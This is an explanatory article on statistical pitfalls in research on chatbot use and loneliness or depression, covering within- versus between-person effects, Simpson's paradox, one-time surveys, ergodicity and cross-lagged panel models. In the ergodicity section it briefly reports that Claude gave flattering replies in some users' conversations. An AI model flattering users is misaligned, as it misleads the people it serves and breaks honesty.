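# Within-person and between-person effects in research on AI harms to users

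## Comparing users with each other and comparing a user with themselves

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT mostly for practical matters like writing and looking things up. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer a persona to talk to, which some users treat as a friend or a romantic partner. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, puts the number of people using generative AI at over a billion, and researchers want to know what the habit does to them. In its everyday form the question is whether using a chatbot more makes people lonelier. That is really three questions:

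- Are people who use chatbots a lot lonelier than people who use them little?
- Is the same person lonelier in weeks when they use a chatbot more than they usually do?
- Would that person have been less lonely if they had used it less?

The two comparisons can give different answers. Heavy users could be the loneliest people in a sample and still feel better in the weeks when they use the chatbot most. Neither finding would show what would happen if they cut down.

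Besides loneliness, researchers measure depressive symptoms, emotional dependence on the chatbot and the time people spend with others. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises an earlier study of ChatGPT in which longer conversations were associated with more loneliness, less socialising and more emotional dependence, though the differences were small. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, describes an analysis of Reddit posts in which Replika users showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking than comparison groups did.

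### Two associations and a causal effect

A *person mean* is a person's average on some measure over a study, which researchers treat as that person's usual level. Someone who uses a chatbot for 4, 5 and 6 hours in three successive weeks has a person mean of 5 hours. The *between-person association* is the relationship between people's usual levels of two things, such as when people who usually use chatbots more are also usually lonelier.

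Much of what we know about companion apps comes from research that mostly compares users with each other. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The analysis accounted for earlier engagement and wellbeing, but with two measurements a year apart, it still mostly compares some users with others.

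The *within-person association* is how two things go together over time in the same person, as when someone is lonelier in weeks of heavier use than in their other weeks. It depends only on departures from the person's own mean, not on their usual levels. Hamaker (2024), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation*, points out that whether a score is high or low can depend on whether it is compared with the person's own mean or with other people's scores. Seven hours of chatbot use in a week may be high compared with most people's use but low for someone who averages eight.

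The between-person and within-person associations need not match. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of talking and happiness. Talkative people might be happier than quiet people, or people might be happier on days when they talk more than usual, and the two patterns can differ in size or even in sign. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, repeats an example from the literature in which a bout of intense exercise can trigger a heart attack in some people, though regular exercise lowers the risk for most.

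A *causal effect* is the difference between a person's outcome under one level of use and the outcome the same person would have had under another. If a user, B, spends six hours with a chatbot in one week, Y(6) is B's loneliness at the end of that week, and Y(4) is what B's loneliness would have been at the end of the same week with four hours of use. The effect of the two extra hours is Y(6) − Y(4). Only one of these outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the effect for B.

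Researchers can still estimate the average effect over many people. If people are randomly assigned to use AI more or less, the two groups would on average have had the same outcomes under the same treatment, so the difference between their average scores estimates the average individual effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly split 625 regular ChatGPT users into two groups and blocked one from AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. This is a small average effect, and it doesn't show which of the 306 people in that group benefited from stopping.

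Psychologists often speak of "between-person effects" and "within-person effects", but Rohrer and Murayama stress that these labels do not make either quantity causal. If heavy users are lonelier, chatbots may have made them so, lonely people may look for company in chatbots, or something stable, such as living alone, may lead to both heavy use and loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found some evidence in both directions, but warned that their analyses were exploratory.

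Following the same person over time removes some confounding, but not all of it. If someone lived alone both last week and this week, living alone cannot explain why they are lonelier this week. But a quarrel may both make them lonelier and lead them to use the chatbot. A within-person association can also miss a real effect. If chatbot use gradually weakens someone's friendships over several years, a three-week study of short-term changes is unlikely to detect it.

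### How much of the variation lies between people

When researchers measure many people many times, the scores vary partly because people have different usual levels and partly because each person's scores move around their own usual level. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same usual level and 1 if no one ever departs from their own.

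Loneliness tends to have a fairly high intraclass correlation. *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025) reported values of 0.68 to 0.70, so a little over two thirds of the variance that the model's predictors did not explain came from differences between people. Roughly a third came from changes within people over time, which a researcher cannot separate from those differences by surveying everyone once.

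### Three users over three weeks

Suppose researchers follow three invented users for three weeks, recording hours of chatbot use and a loneliness score from 0 to 10.

| User | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Person mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour, loneliness 3 | 2 hours, 2.5 | 3 hours, 2 | 2 hours, 2.5 |
| B | 4 hours, loneliness 5.5 | 5 hours, 5 | 6 hours, 4.5 | 5 hours, 5 |
| C | 7 hours, loneliness 8 | 8 hours, 7.5 | 9 hours, 7 | 8 hours, 7.5 |

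Read along any row and loneliness falls by half a point for each extra hour. The within-person slope is −0.5, and it is the same for all three users. (Real people would differ.)

The last column suggests the opposite. From A to C, usual use rises by 6 hours and usual loneliness by 5 points, so the between-person slope is 5/6, or about +0.83 points per hour.

A single line fitted through all nine points, ignoring which user each point belongs to, has a slope of +0.70. This pooled slope is the sum of the products of each point's deviations from the overall means (5 for both hours and loneliness), which is 42, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in hours, which is 60.

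To see where 0.70 comes from, split each deviation in two: how far the week was from the person's own mean, and how far that person's mean was from the overall mean. The squared deviations in hours then divide into 6 within people and 54 between them. The products divide into −3 within people, which is −0.5 × 6, and 45 between them, which is 0.833 × 54. So:

pooled slope = (−0.5 × 6 + 0.833 × 54) / 60 = 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.70

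The pooled slope is the average of the other two, weighted by the share of the variance in use at each level. A tenth of the variance in hours is within people and nine tenths is between them, so the between-person slope all but decides the result. (Statisticians estimate the intraclass correlation with a small correction for sample size, which makes it 0.897 in this example instead of 0.90.)

Sanders and Konold (2023), in *X Matters Too*, call the pooled slope a "blended slope" and write the same rule as the within-person slope plus an error. The error is the between-person share times the gap between the two slopes. In this example, the share is nine tenths and the gap is 1.33, so the error is about 1.2 and the pooled slope is −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.70. If the two slopes were equal, or if everyone had the same usual level of use, the pooled slope would equal the within-person slope.

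The weights depend on who is in the sample. If a study recruited people whose usual hours are similar but whose weeks vary a lot, so that only a tenth of the variance in use lay between them, the pooled slope would be 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.833, or about −0.37, with both slopes unchanged. Two research teams could therefore report opposite signs for the link between chatbot use and loneliness, even if their samples had the same within-person slope and the same between-person slope.

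The usual correction for repeated measurements doesn't solve this problem either. Because nine scores from three people are not nine independent observations, analysts often adjust the margin of error with cluster-robust standard errors. In simulations, Sanders and Konold found that this improves the margin of error but leaves the slope exactly as biased as before. Separating the two levels takes a further step, such as subtracting each person's mean hours from their hours before fitting the line.

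A negative slope within people seems plausible for chatbots over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports a week-long study in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. This does not contradict the trial in which two weeks without AI also reduced loneliness, because that trial looked at a longer period and at assistants that people used mainly for productivity. A chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening while taking up time that would otherwise go to friends.

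### Simpson's paradox

The three users are a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a whole population reverses inside every group that makes it up. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The best-known illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) presents with simplified figures. Overall, the university admitted 84% of the men who applied and 78% of the women. But both faculties admitted women at a higher rate than men, 97% against 91% in one and 33% against 20% in the other. The overall rate for women was lower because 300 of the 1,000 women had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants, compared with 100 of the 1,000 men.

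In chatbot data, each person corresponds to a faculty and each of their weeks to an applicant. Kievit and colleagues argue that psychologists are especially vulnerable to this version because they often measure differences between people and then draw conclusions about what happens within a person. In their example, drinking coffee might make everyone more neurotic, but coffee drinkers might still be less neurotic than other people because people who worry less about their health drink more coffee.

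In one simulation of random tables with two groups and two yes-or-no variables, 1.67% of the tables showed a full reversal. That figure is hard to apply to real studies, because their data are not random. A reversal is also only the most visible form of the problem. When the between-person and within-person slopes have the same sign but very different sizes, using one in place of the other can mislead readers just as badly about how much a change in use would matter.

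*Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* reports that when people used fewer apps than they usually did, they tended to have lost more interest in things, a common symptom of depression. When people were compared with each other, those who used fewer apps tended to have lost less interest, but this association was not statistically significant. So a drop in someone's app count might be a warning sign, but the study did not show that a habitually low count was one.

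### When the pooled slope is close to zero

The error can also hide a harm. If A, B and C keep the same hours as before, but each scores 4.5, 5 and 5.5 on loneliness over the three weeks, then every user is half a point lonelier for each extra hour. Because all three have the same usual loneliness of 5, the between-person slope is zero. The pooled slope is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = +0.05.

If the within-person slope is causal, each extra hour of use raises every user's loneliness by half a point, but the pooled estimate is only a tenth of that. The pooled line predicts that loneliness will be only 0.4 points higher in the heaviest week in the data (C's nine hours) than in the lightest (A's one hour), which most readers would find reassuring.

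Reporting a correlation instead of a slope changes the result, but not dependably. *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* (Hamaker, 2024) shows that the cross-sectional correlation is a weighted sum of the within-person and between-person correlations, with weights that need not add up to one. The weights depend on how the variance in both use and loneliness divides between the two levels. The weight on the within-person correlation is the square root of the product of the within-person shares of variance in use and in loneliness. In the invented data, all the variance in loneliness is within people, so this weight is √(0.1 × 1) and the cross-sectional correlation is 0.32, which is large enough for a researcher to notice.

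Real loneliness scores also differ between people for reasons unrelated to use. If those differences account for 70% of the variance, the weight on the within-person correlation falls to √(0.1 × 0.3), or 0.17. With a more realistic within-person correlation of 0.3 instead of a perfect one, the pooled correlation is about 0.05.

Something can affect everyone from week to week without changing their usual levels if its effects are short-lived or if people get used to their own normal amount. Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cooking for others is food for the soul*, found a similar pattern with a pleasant activity. People felt happier than usual while cooking for someone else, but those who did this a lot were not reliably happier overall. Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in Daily Life*, ask when effects within people turn into differences between them. This question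 remains even when an experiment has shown that the within-person effect is causal.

### Finding people at risk and helping them

Someone who knows only the original three users' hours of chatbot use and wants to find the loneliest should pick C. The between-person association supports that choice whether or not chatbots caused C's loneliness. Similarly, doctors can use age to decide whom to screen, even though patients can't change their age.

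The pooled slope predicts that cutting down from eight hours to four would make C 2.8 points less lonely, while C's own record predicts that it would make C 2 points lonelier. C's record is the better starting point for advising C because it is about C, but it covers three weeks in which other things may also have been changing, and C never came near four hours in any of them.

Cooper, Turner and Conner (2025), in *From surviving to thriving*, make the same distinction with sleep. One can ask whether John, who sleeps better than Jane, also feels better than she does, or whether John feels better after nights when he sleeps well. The second question is closer to what people want to know, which is whether the same person would benefit from doing something differently.

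In the second set of invented data, hours of use would not help identify lonely people, because all three users have the same usual level of loneliness. But if the slope is causal, all three would benefit from using the chatbot less.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the people who spent the most time with AI each day gained the most from two weeks without it. People with older ChatGPT accounts, however, saw larger drops in loneliness. The daily hours were self-reported, and the study included only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so it provides no evidence about very light users. Among the people studied, heavy daily use would have been a poor guide to who would benefit from a break.

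## One-time surveys: what a correlation between chatbot use and wellbeing can show

A one-time survey, or cross-sectional survey, measures each person's chatbot use and wellbeing once. Researchers then usually fit a regression such as

loneliness = b₀ + b₁ × use + b₂ × age + b₃ × income + e

with one row of data per person, where e is everything the equation leaves out. The coefficient b₁ is the average difference in loneliness between people who differ by one unit of use but have the same age and income. Because nobody answers twice, there is no person mean to subtract, and b₁ is a pooled slope, like the +0.70 for the three invented users.

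### What the main surveys found

The largest survey covers general use of AI. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) asked 20,847 adults across the 50 US states in April and May 2025 how often they used generative AI. They measured depressive symptoms with the PHQ-9, a nine-question checklist scored from 0 to 27. After adjusting for sociodemographic characteristics, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The confidence intervals for these two differences overlap almost entirely, so the survey gives no evidence that symptoms are higher among people who use AI more than once a day than among those who use it once.

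Daily users also had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Journalists rounded this to 30%, and some treated the odds as probabilities. For example, Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, wrote that daily users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. If 20% of the comparison group had at least moderate symptoms, their odds would be 0.25. The daily users' odds would then be 0.32, which corresponds to 24%, or about four more people in every hundred.

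Kaldi's press summary, *Is AI use linked to depression?*, described "modest increases" in users' symptoms, but Perlis and colleagues measured each person's symptoms only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's symptoms had increased. Kaldi also wrote that the link was particularly clear in younger users, but the largest estimate was for people aged 45 to 64.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of the companion app Character.AI. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots and scored wellbeing with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. More intensive users had higher wellbeing, but people who gave companionship as their main reason for using the app had lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This gap was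 wider among those who used the app intensively or told the chatbot a lot about themselves.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, found no direct link between use and loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their statistical model accounted for about half the variance in loneliness, and the factors that mattered included neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use. But if heavy use leads to problematic use, which makes people lonelier, the coefficient for use will leave out this indirect harm because the model holds problematic use constant.

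### Anthropic's study of Claude users

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed about 2,000 users of its chatbot, Claude. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and Anthropic matched their answers to usage records. Faisal reports that active minutes, active days, number of conversations and length of time as a user had almost no relationship to any of the four ratings. But people who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit gave higher ratings on all four, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge.

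The two results are not quite comparable, because usage came from the company's records, while deliberateness and wellbeing came from the same questionnaire. Someone answering in a bad week may be gloomier about both their relationships and their self-control, which would raise the correlation between deliberateness and wellbeing but not the one between logged minutes and wellbeing. The records also cover only Claude, so someone who mostly used another company's chatbot would count as a light user.

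Anthropic wrote its own wellbeing questions, and critics asked why it had not used established scales. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), reports that the questions had an internal consistency of 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that answers to related questions agreed perfectly. Random error in the answers shrinks correlations. If the usage records were perfectly accurate, the observed correlation would be the true one multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is about 0.8. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.24, so unreliable questions alone cannot explain a result close to zero.

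Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026, and 624 of them (28%) answered again in September. Their average capability rating fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and the other ratings hardly moved. People whose use of Claude rose over the six months became slightly more confident in their capabilities, according to 凤凰网. Stable differences between people cannot explain this link, because it compares changes in the same people, but a new job could raise both someone's use of Claude and their confidence. The overall fall does not show that AI lowered anyone's confidence, because the study did not follow a group of nonusers and many young people start a course or a job around September.

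### Two Chinese surveys with opposite signs

Two surveys published in autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, found that heavier users were lonelier.

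| | Chen and colleagues | Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou | 843 people aged 18 to 29 |
| Recruitment | Six community health centres and nearby neighbourhoods | An online survey platform; only recent users of companion AI could take part |
| Comparison | 168 people who used AI for company with 259 who did not | Heavier users with lighter users |
| Measure of use | Any use for company or emotional support in the past three months | Agreement with seven statements about using AI for chat and company |
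| Loneliness scale | 3 to 9 | 1 to 4 |
| Adjusted result | Users scored 1.175 points lower, at average social connectedness | Loneliness was 0.254 points higher for each extra point on the five-point use scale |

Neither difference is trivial. The older users and nonusers differed in loneliness by about 0.7 standard deviations. Among the young adults, a difference of one standard deviation in use went with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in loneliness.

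The two studies covered different age groups and also used different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared users with nonusers, while Xiao compared users with one another. Both results could hold in one population. If nonusers averaged 6 on a loneliness scale, light users 4 and heavy users 5, users would be less lonely than nonusers, and heavy users would be lonelier than light ones. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this among the 168 users in their sample. Each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on AI was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even between people who used AI equally often.

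Xiao's measure of "use" also reflects how strongly people agreed with statements such as that they used AI simply for chatting and companionship, rather than just how much they used it. The analysis adjusted for hours per day, so the coefficient of 0.254 compares people who spent similar time with companion AI but differed in how strongly they agreed. Agreement with the statements had a stronger correlation with loneliness (0.35) than hours per day did (0.20). This is consistent with the other surveys, in which the purpose or style of use was more informative than the quantity. But people choose their purposes partly because of how they already feel.

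### How a correlation can arise without harm

**Lonely people may seek out chatbots.** Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Chatbots arrive, and 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others start using them. That makes 60 lonely users and 80 who are not lonely. If the chatbots have no effect on anyone, 43% of users will be lonely, compared with 16% of nonusers. Even if chatbots end loneliness for a quarter of the lonely users, 32% of users will still be lonely, about twice the rate among nonusers. A one-time survey would then link chatbot use to more loneliness, even though chatbots had reduced it.

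Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of selection. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main use, but they did not use the chatbots more intensively overall. Selection could therefore help explain why companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing when overall intensity was not. The same pattern would appear if seeking companionship from a chatbot reduced wellbeing, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

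Selection can also make chatbot use appear beneficial. Among the older people in Guangzhou, 18% of users had a primary education or less, compared with 31% of nonusers. Chen and colleagues adjusted for education and for confidence with smartphone apps, but had no record of how lonely people had been before they started using chatbots or why they started. Perhaps older people who take up a new technology are less lonely to begin with.

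**Stable traits or circumstances may drive both use and loneliness.** Someone prone to worry may ask a chatbot for reassurance several times a day and also feel lonely for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Working nights could have a similar effect. In the simplest case, where one trait is the only reason two things go together, their correlation is the product of the trait's correlations with each:

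correlation of use and loneliness = (correlation of trait and use) × (correlation of trait and loneliness)

A trait that correlates 0.4 with chatbot use and 0.5 with loneliness produces a correlation of 0.20 between use and loneliness. To produce Xiao's 0.35 alone, a trait would need correlations of about 0.6 with both, which is high for a single trait. Several traits with weaker correlations could more easily produce it together.

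Adjustment removes only the confounding that researchers have measured well. Perlis and colleagues found that daily AI use was more common among people with higher incomes and more education. Such people tend to have fewer depressive symptoms, so these differences would tend to hide a link between AI use and depression. Daily users were also younger, which would tend to exaggerate it. Age, income and education are easy to ask about, but a recent divorce or a lifelong tendency to worry may confound the link more.

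A survey may find a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness only because lonely heavy users were more likely to take part. Suppose use and loneliness are unrelated among 1,000 people, who fall into four groups of 250: lonely heavy users, lonely light users, heavy users who are not lonely, and light users who are not lonely. Researchers advertise a survey about loneliness and AI. The topic appeals most to lonely heavy users, and 40% of them take part, compared with 10% of each other group. The sample then has 100 lonely heavy users and 25 people from each other group, so 80% of its heavy users are lonely, compared with 50% of its light users.

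A different advertisement could reverse the sign. If being lonely or being a heavy user is reason enough to respond, 40% of the first three groups may take part and 10% of the last. Now half of the heavy users in the sample are lonely, compared with 80% of the light users. In general, recruitment multiplies the true odds ratio by

(rate for lonely heavy users × rate for people who are neither) / (rate for heavy users who are not lonely × rate for lonely light users)

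In the first case this is 4, and in the second it is 0.25. Even a slight imbalance matters when the association is small. If 12.9% of depressed daily users answered a survey and 10% of everyone else did, the odds ratio in the survey would be 1.29 with no association in the population. There is no particular reason to think this happened to Perlis and colleagues, but they did not draw their respondents at random, and weighting a sample to match the population's age and sex would not correct the problem.

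Liu and colleagues and Xiao surveyed current users, so their samples also leave out people who gave up a companion app because it made them miserable and people who felt better and no longer needed it. In Guangzhou, researchers recruited people at health centres and community activities, where they were unlikely to meet the most isolated.

All of these processes can operate alongside a real effect. Showing that a correlation could arise without harm does not show that it did.

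### Ergodicity

Even a survey with a perfect sample and no confounding might not show how any one person changes over time. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar explained why, using the mathematical idea of *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same statistics as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die a thousand times will get about the same spread of numbers as a thousand people who roll once each, provided that all the dice are alike and none wears down.

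The argument runs as follows:

1. A survey measures how people differ from each other at one time.
2. Questions about harm to a user concern how that person changes over time.
3. Results about differences between people are certain to hold for one person over time only if everyone follows the same process, with the same average, variability and associations, and that process stays the same over time.
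4. Human feelings and habits usually fail at least one of these conditions.
5. So a survey result is not certain to hold for any one person over time.

The first two premises describe the method and the question. The third is mathematical, and its first condition is called *homogeneity* and its second *stationarity*. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* likewise treats ergodicity as the condition for applying group results to individuals.

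The fourth premise is an empirical claim that seems to hold for chatbots. Homogeneity fails if people have different usual levels of loneliness, and differences between people can account for about two thirds of the variance in loneliness. Stationarity is doubtful because users get used to chatbots and companies keep changing them. Someone who used Claude for the same number of hours in spring and in September, for example, was using a slightly different product. 凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's spring sample, Claude gave clearly flattering replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's, and that by September the figures had mostly dropped below 1%.

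In 2018 Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus tested how much results within people differ from results between people, using six samples of people measured repeatedly. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarises their findings. The variance was up to four times as large within individuals as within groups, and the average correlations within people differed clearly from the correlations between people. For example, in comparisons between people, those who felt more fear always tended to avoid more. Within individuals, the relationship varied. Fear and avoidance were unrelated in one subgroup, and a small number of people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

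People with mood disorders have higher cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 individuals one by one and found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. Speelman and McGann (2020) conclude in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* that averages from a sample do not justify claims about its individual members. They want researchers to look at how many people show an effect.

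Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied to Fisher and his coauthors in 2019 that ergodicity is sufficient for generalising from groups to individuals but not necessary. Suppose the invented users A, B and C still have different usual levels of use and loneliness, but usual loneliness is half a point lower for each extra hour of usual use. Suppose each of them is also half a point less lonely in weeks with an extra hour of use. Homogeneity fails because their averages differ, but a survey would find a slope of −0.5, which is correct for all three. So when ergodicity fails, a survey result is not guaranteed to hold for individuals, but it may still be right about them.

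Some of the variation between people's estimated correlations is also noise. If a person's true correlation between two feelings is 0.3 and researchers estimate it from 50 independent measurements, the estimate can easily fall anywhere from 0.02 to 0.53. Measurements taken close together resemble each other and carry less information, so the real range is wider. A few negative estimates therefore do not prove that the true correlation is negative for anyone.

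### What surveys are good for

Surveys can estimate how common something is if the sample resembles the population and the question is clear. Perlis and colleagues found that about 10% of their respondents used AI at least daily, but their survey was on the internet, so it missed people who are seldom or never online. Chen and colleagues found that 39% of their sample of older people in Guangzhou used AI for company, but they do not present this as the city's rate.

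How companionship is measured matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues found that only 11.8% of Character.AI users chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as friend or romantic partner. Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. A company could truthfully report any of these figures as the share of its users who have AI companions.

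A survey can also help identify people to look out for. In these samples, people who used a companion app mainly for company, or who felt unsettled when it was unavailable, were worse off on average, so a counsellor might reasonably ask such users how they are doing.

The surveys also suggest hypotheses for stronger studies to test. Xiao found that people's reports that AI had replaced time with friends and family accounted for about a third of the association between companion use and loneliness. Those questions asked respondents to attribute the change to AI, so the answers cannot show that the change happened. A study that recorded how people spent their time could show whether it did.

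Research on social media has already shown the limits of one-time surveys. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 prominent reviews of research on young people's technology use and mental health. The underlying studies were mostly cross-sectional, and their results varied widely. Associations were weaker in studies that accounted for earlier mental health, as one would expect if low mood leads people to use social media more. In two of the meta-analyses, better studies found smaller or less varied effects.

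Mansfield and colleagues argue that scientists and journalists nevertheless read such correlations as causes, and that governments then acted on them. One of their examples is South Korea, which barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 to 2021, although research suggested the law had no effect. A government might reasonably take a precaution with few drawbacks before there is causal evidence, but a correlation cannot show whether it will work.

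They expect the same mistakes in research on AI, and "AI use" may be an even vaguer measure than screen time, since it covers homework help, a simulated partner and the software that selects what people see online. They advise defining the causal question before choosing a method. "Does AI harm teenagers?" is too vague to test, but a study could test whether teenagers who use a companion app would be less lonely if they spent an hour less on it each day for three months.

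## Panel surveys: following the same users over months

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions more than once, and researchers call each round a *wave*. Unlike a one-time survey, a panel can record whether someone was already lonely when they started talking to a chatbot. But most panels of chatbot users have had only two to four waves. With so few measurements per person, the conclusions depend heavily on which statistical model researchers use.

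### The classic cross-lagged panel model

For many years psychologists mostly analysed panels with the *cross-lagged panel model*, which consists of two regressions:

loneliness now = a₁ + b₁ × loneliness last time + c₁ × use last time + e₁

use now = a₂ + b₂ × use last time + c₂ × loneliness last time + e₂

The cross-lagged path c₁ compares people who were equally lonely at the last wave but differed in how much they used chatbots. If it is positive, the heavier users are now lonelier than the lighter users. The other cross-lagged path, c₂, compares people who used chatbots equally at the last wave but differed in loneliness. Researchers usually standardise the paths, so a path of 0.10 means that a difference of one standard deviation in one variable goes with a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in the other at the next wave.

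Heavy and light users with the same loneliness score often started from different places. A clearly positive c₁ and a c₂ close to zero are therefore not enough to show that use leads to loneliness and not the other way round.

Suppose two people, D and E, both score 6 for loneliness in spring. D uses a chatbot a lot and usually scores 7, but is having a good month. E hardly uses one and usually scores 5, but is having a bad month. By summer both have returned to their usual scores. D, the heavier user, is now two points lonelier than E despite their equal scores in spring. This pushes c₁ up, even though the chatbot had no effect on either of them.

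### How stable differences create a false path

The size of the error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose half the variance in use and half the variance in loneliness come from stable differences between people, and people's usual levels of the two correlate 0.6. The other half of each is departures from the usual level, which last for one wave and have nothing to do with each other. Neither variable affects the other. A large panel would then find these correlations:

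- 0.30 between use and loneliness at the same wave (0.6 × 0.5)
- 0.30 between use at one wave and loneliness at the next, because only the usual levels connect them
- 0.50 between loneliness at one wave and loneliness at the next

The standardised path from use to loneliness is

c₁ = (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.15 / 0.91 = 0.16

and the path from loneliness to use is the same. With 1,000 participants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.22. A researcher could easily write this up as a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier. More participants would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

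*The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (Cao, 2026) derives a general formula for the error. The formula gives the paths below for variations on this example. The correct value is zero in every row.

| Change to the example | Use to loneliness | Loneliness to use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Half of each departure carries over to the next wave | 0.08 | 0.08 |
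| Stable differences make up 80% of the variance in loneliness | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| People are less lonely than usual in waves when they use chatbots more than usual (correlation −0.5) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| People are lonelier than usual in those waves (correlation 0.6) | 0 | 0 |

The error disappears in the last row because the between-person and within-person associations match. It is largest when they have opposite signs, even though a one-time survey would then find a correlation of only 0.05 between use and loneliness. When one variable is more stable than the other, the false path into the more stable variable is smaller. So a researcher who compares c₁ with c₂ to find out which variable drives the other may only learn which one fluctuates more.

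The classic model can also hide an effect. In a set of examples from Cao, the usual levels of two variables correlate −0.5, and half of each departure from the usual level carries over to the next wave. If the variables are chatbot use and loneliness, this correlation means that people who usually use chatbots more are usually less lonely. Using a chatbot more than usual could still make people lonelier later. If the true path for that effect is 0.125, the classic model estimates it as exactly zero. If the true path is 0.10, the model estimates −0.01 from use to loneliness and −0.07 from loneliness to use. A researcher would then conclude that loneliness was the more important driver, even though the only true path ran from use to loneliness.

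### The random-intercept model

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed an alternative in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (2015), now known as the *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* or RI-CLPM. It works as follows:

1. Split each score into three parts, as Speyer, Zhu and colleagues, in *On the importance of considering concurrent effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel modelling*, set out: the average of all participants at that wave, the person's stable difference from the average, and the person's departure from their own expected score at that wave.
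2. Treat the stable differences as random intercepts, one for use and one for loneliness, and let them correlate. This correlation is the between-person association.
3. Use the departures at one wave to predict the departures at the next:

   loneliness departure now = b₁ × loneliness departure last time + c₁ × use departure last time + e₁

   with a matching equation for use.
4. Let the unexplained parts of use and loneliness at the same wave correlate, since a bad month can affect both.

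The path c₁ now measures whether someone who used a chatbot more than usual for them at one wave is lonelier than usual at the next. D's heavy use in spring was normal for D, so it no longer counts towards the path. In the worked example, c₁ and c₂ are both zero, and the correlation of 0.6 appears between the random intercepts. Removing the average at each wave also prevents any winter rise in everyone's loneliness from looking like an effect of chatbots.

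Subtracting each person's own mean can distort the results when there are only three or four scores. An unusually lonely summer raises the person's mean, which makes their spring and autumn scores look lower than usual. This creates an artificial negative correlation between neighbouring waves. The RI-CLPM avoids the problem because it estimates how much usual levels vary and correlate across the whole sample, without calculating a mean for each person.

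The model estimates one set of lagged paths for everyone. If chatbots make some people lonelier and others less lonely, it estimates an average of the two effects. Dynamic structural equation models let the paths differ between people, but they need many more measurements.

### Why it needs three waves

Suppose loneliness scores have a variance of 1 at each of two waves and correlate 0.75 between them. Three quarters of the variance could come from stable differences between users, with departures from a user's stable level gone by the next wave. Or users could have no stable levels of their own, with three quarters of any departure from the group average carrying over. A mixture is also possible, and two waves of data fit all of these explanations equally well.

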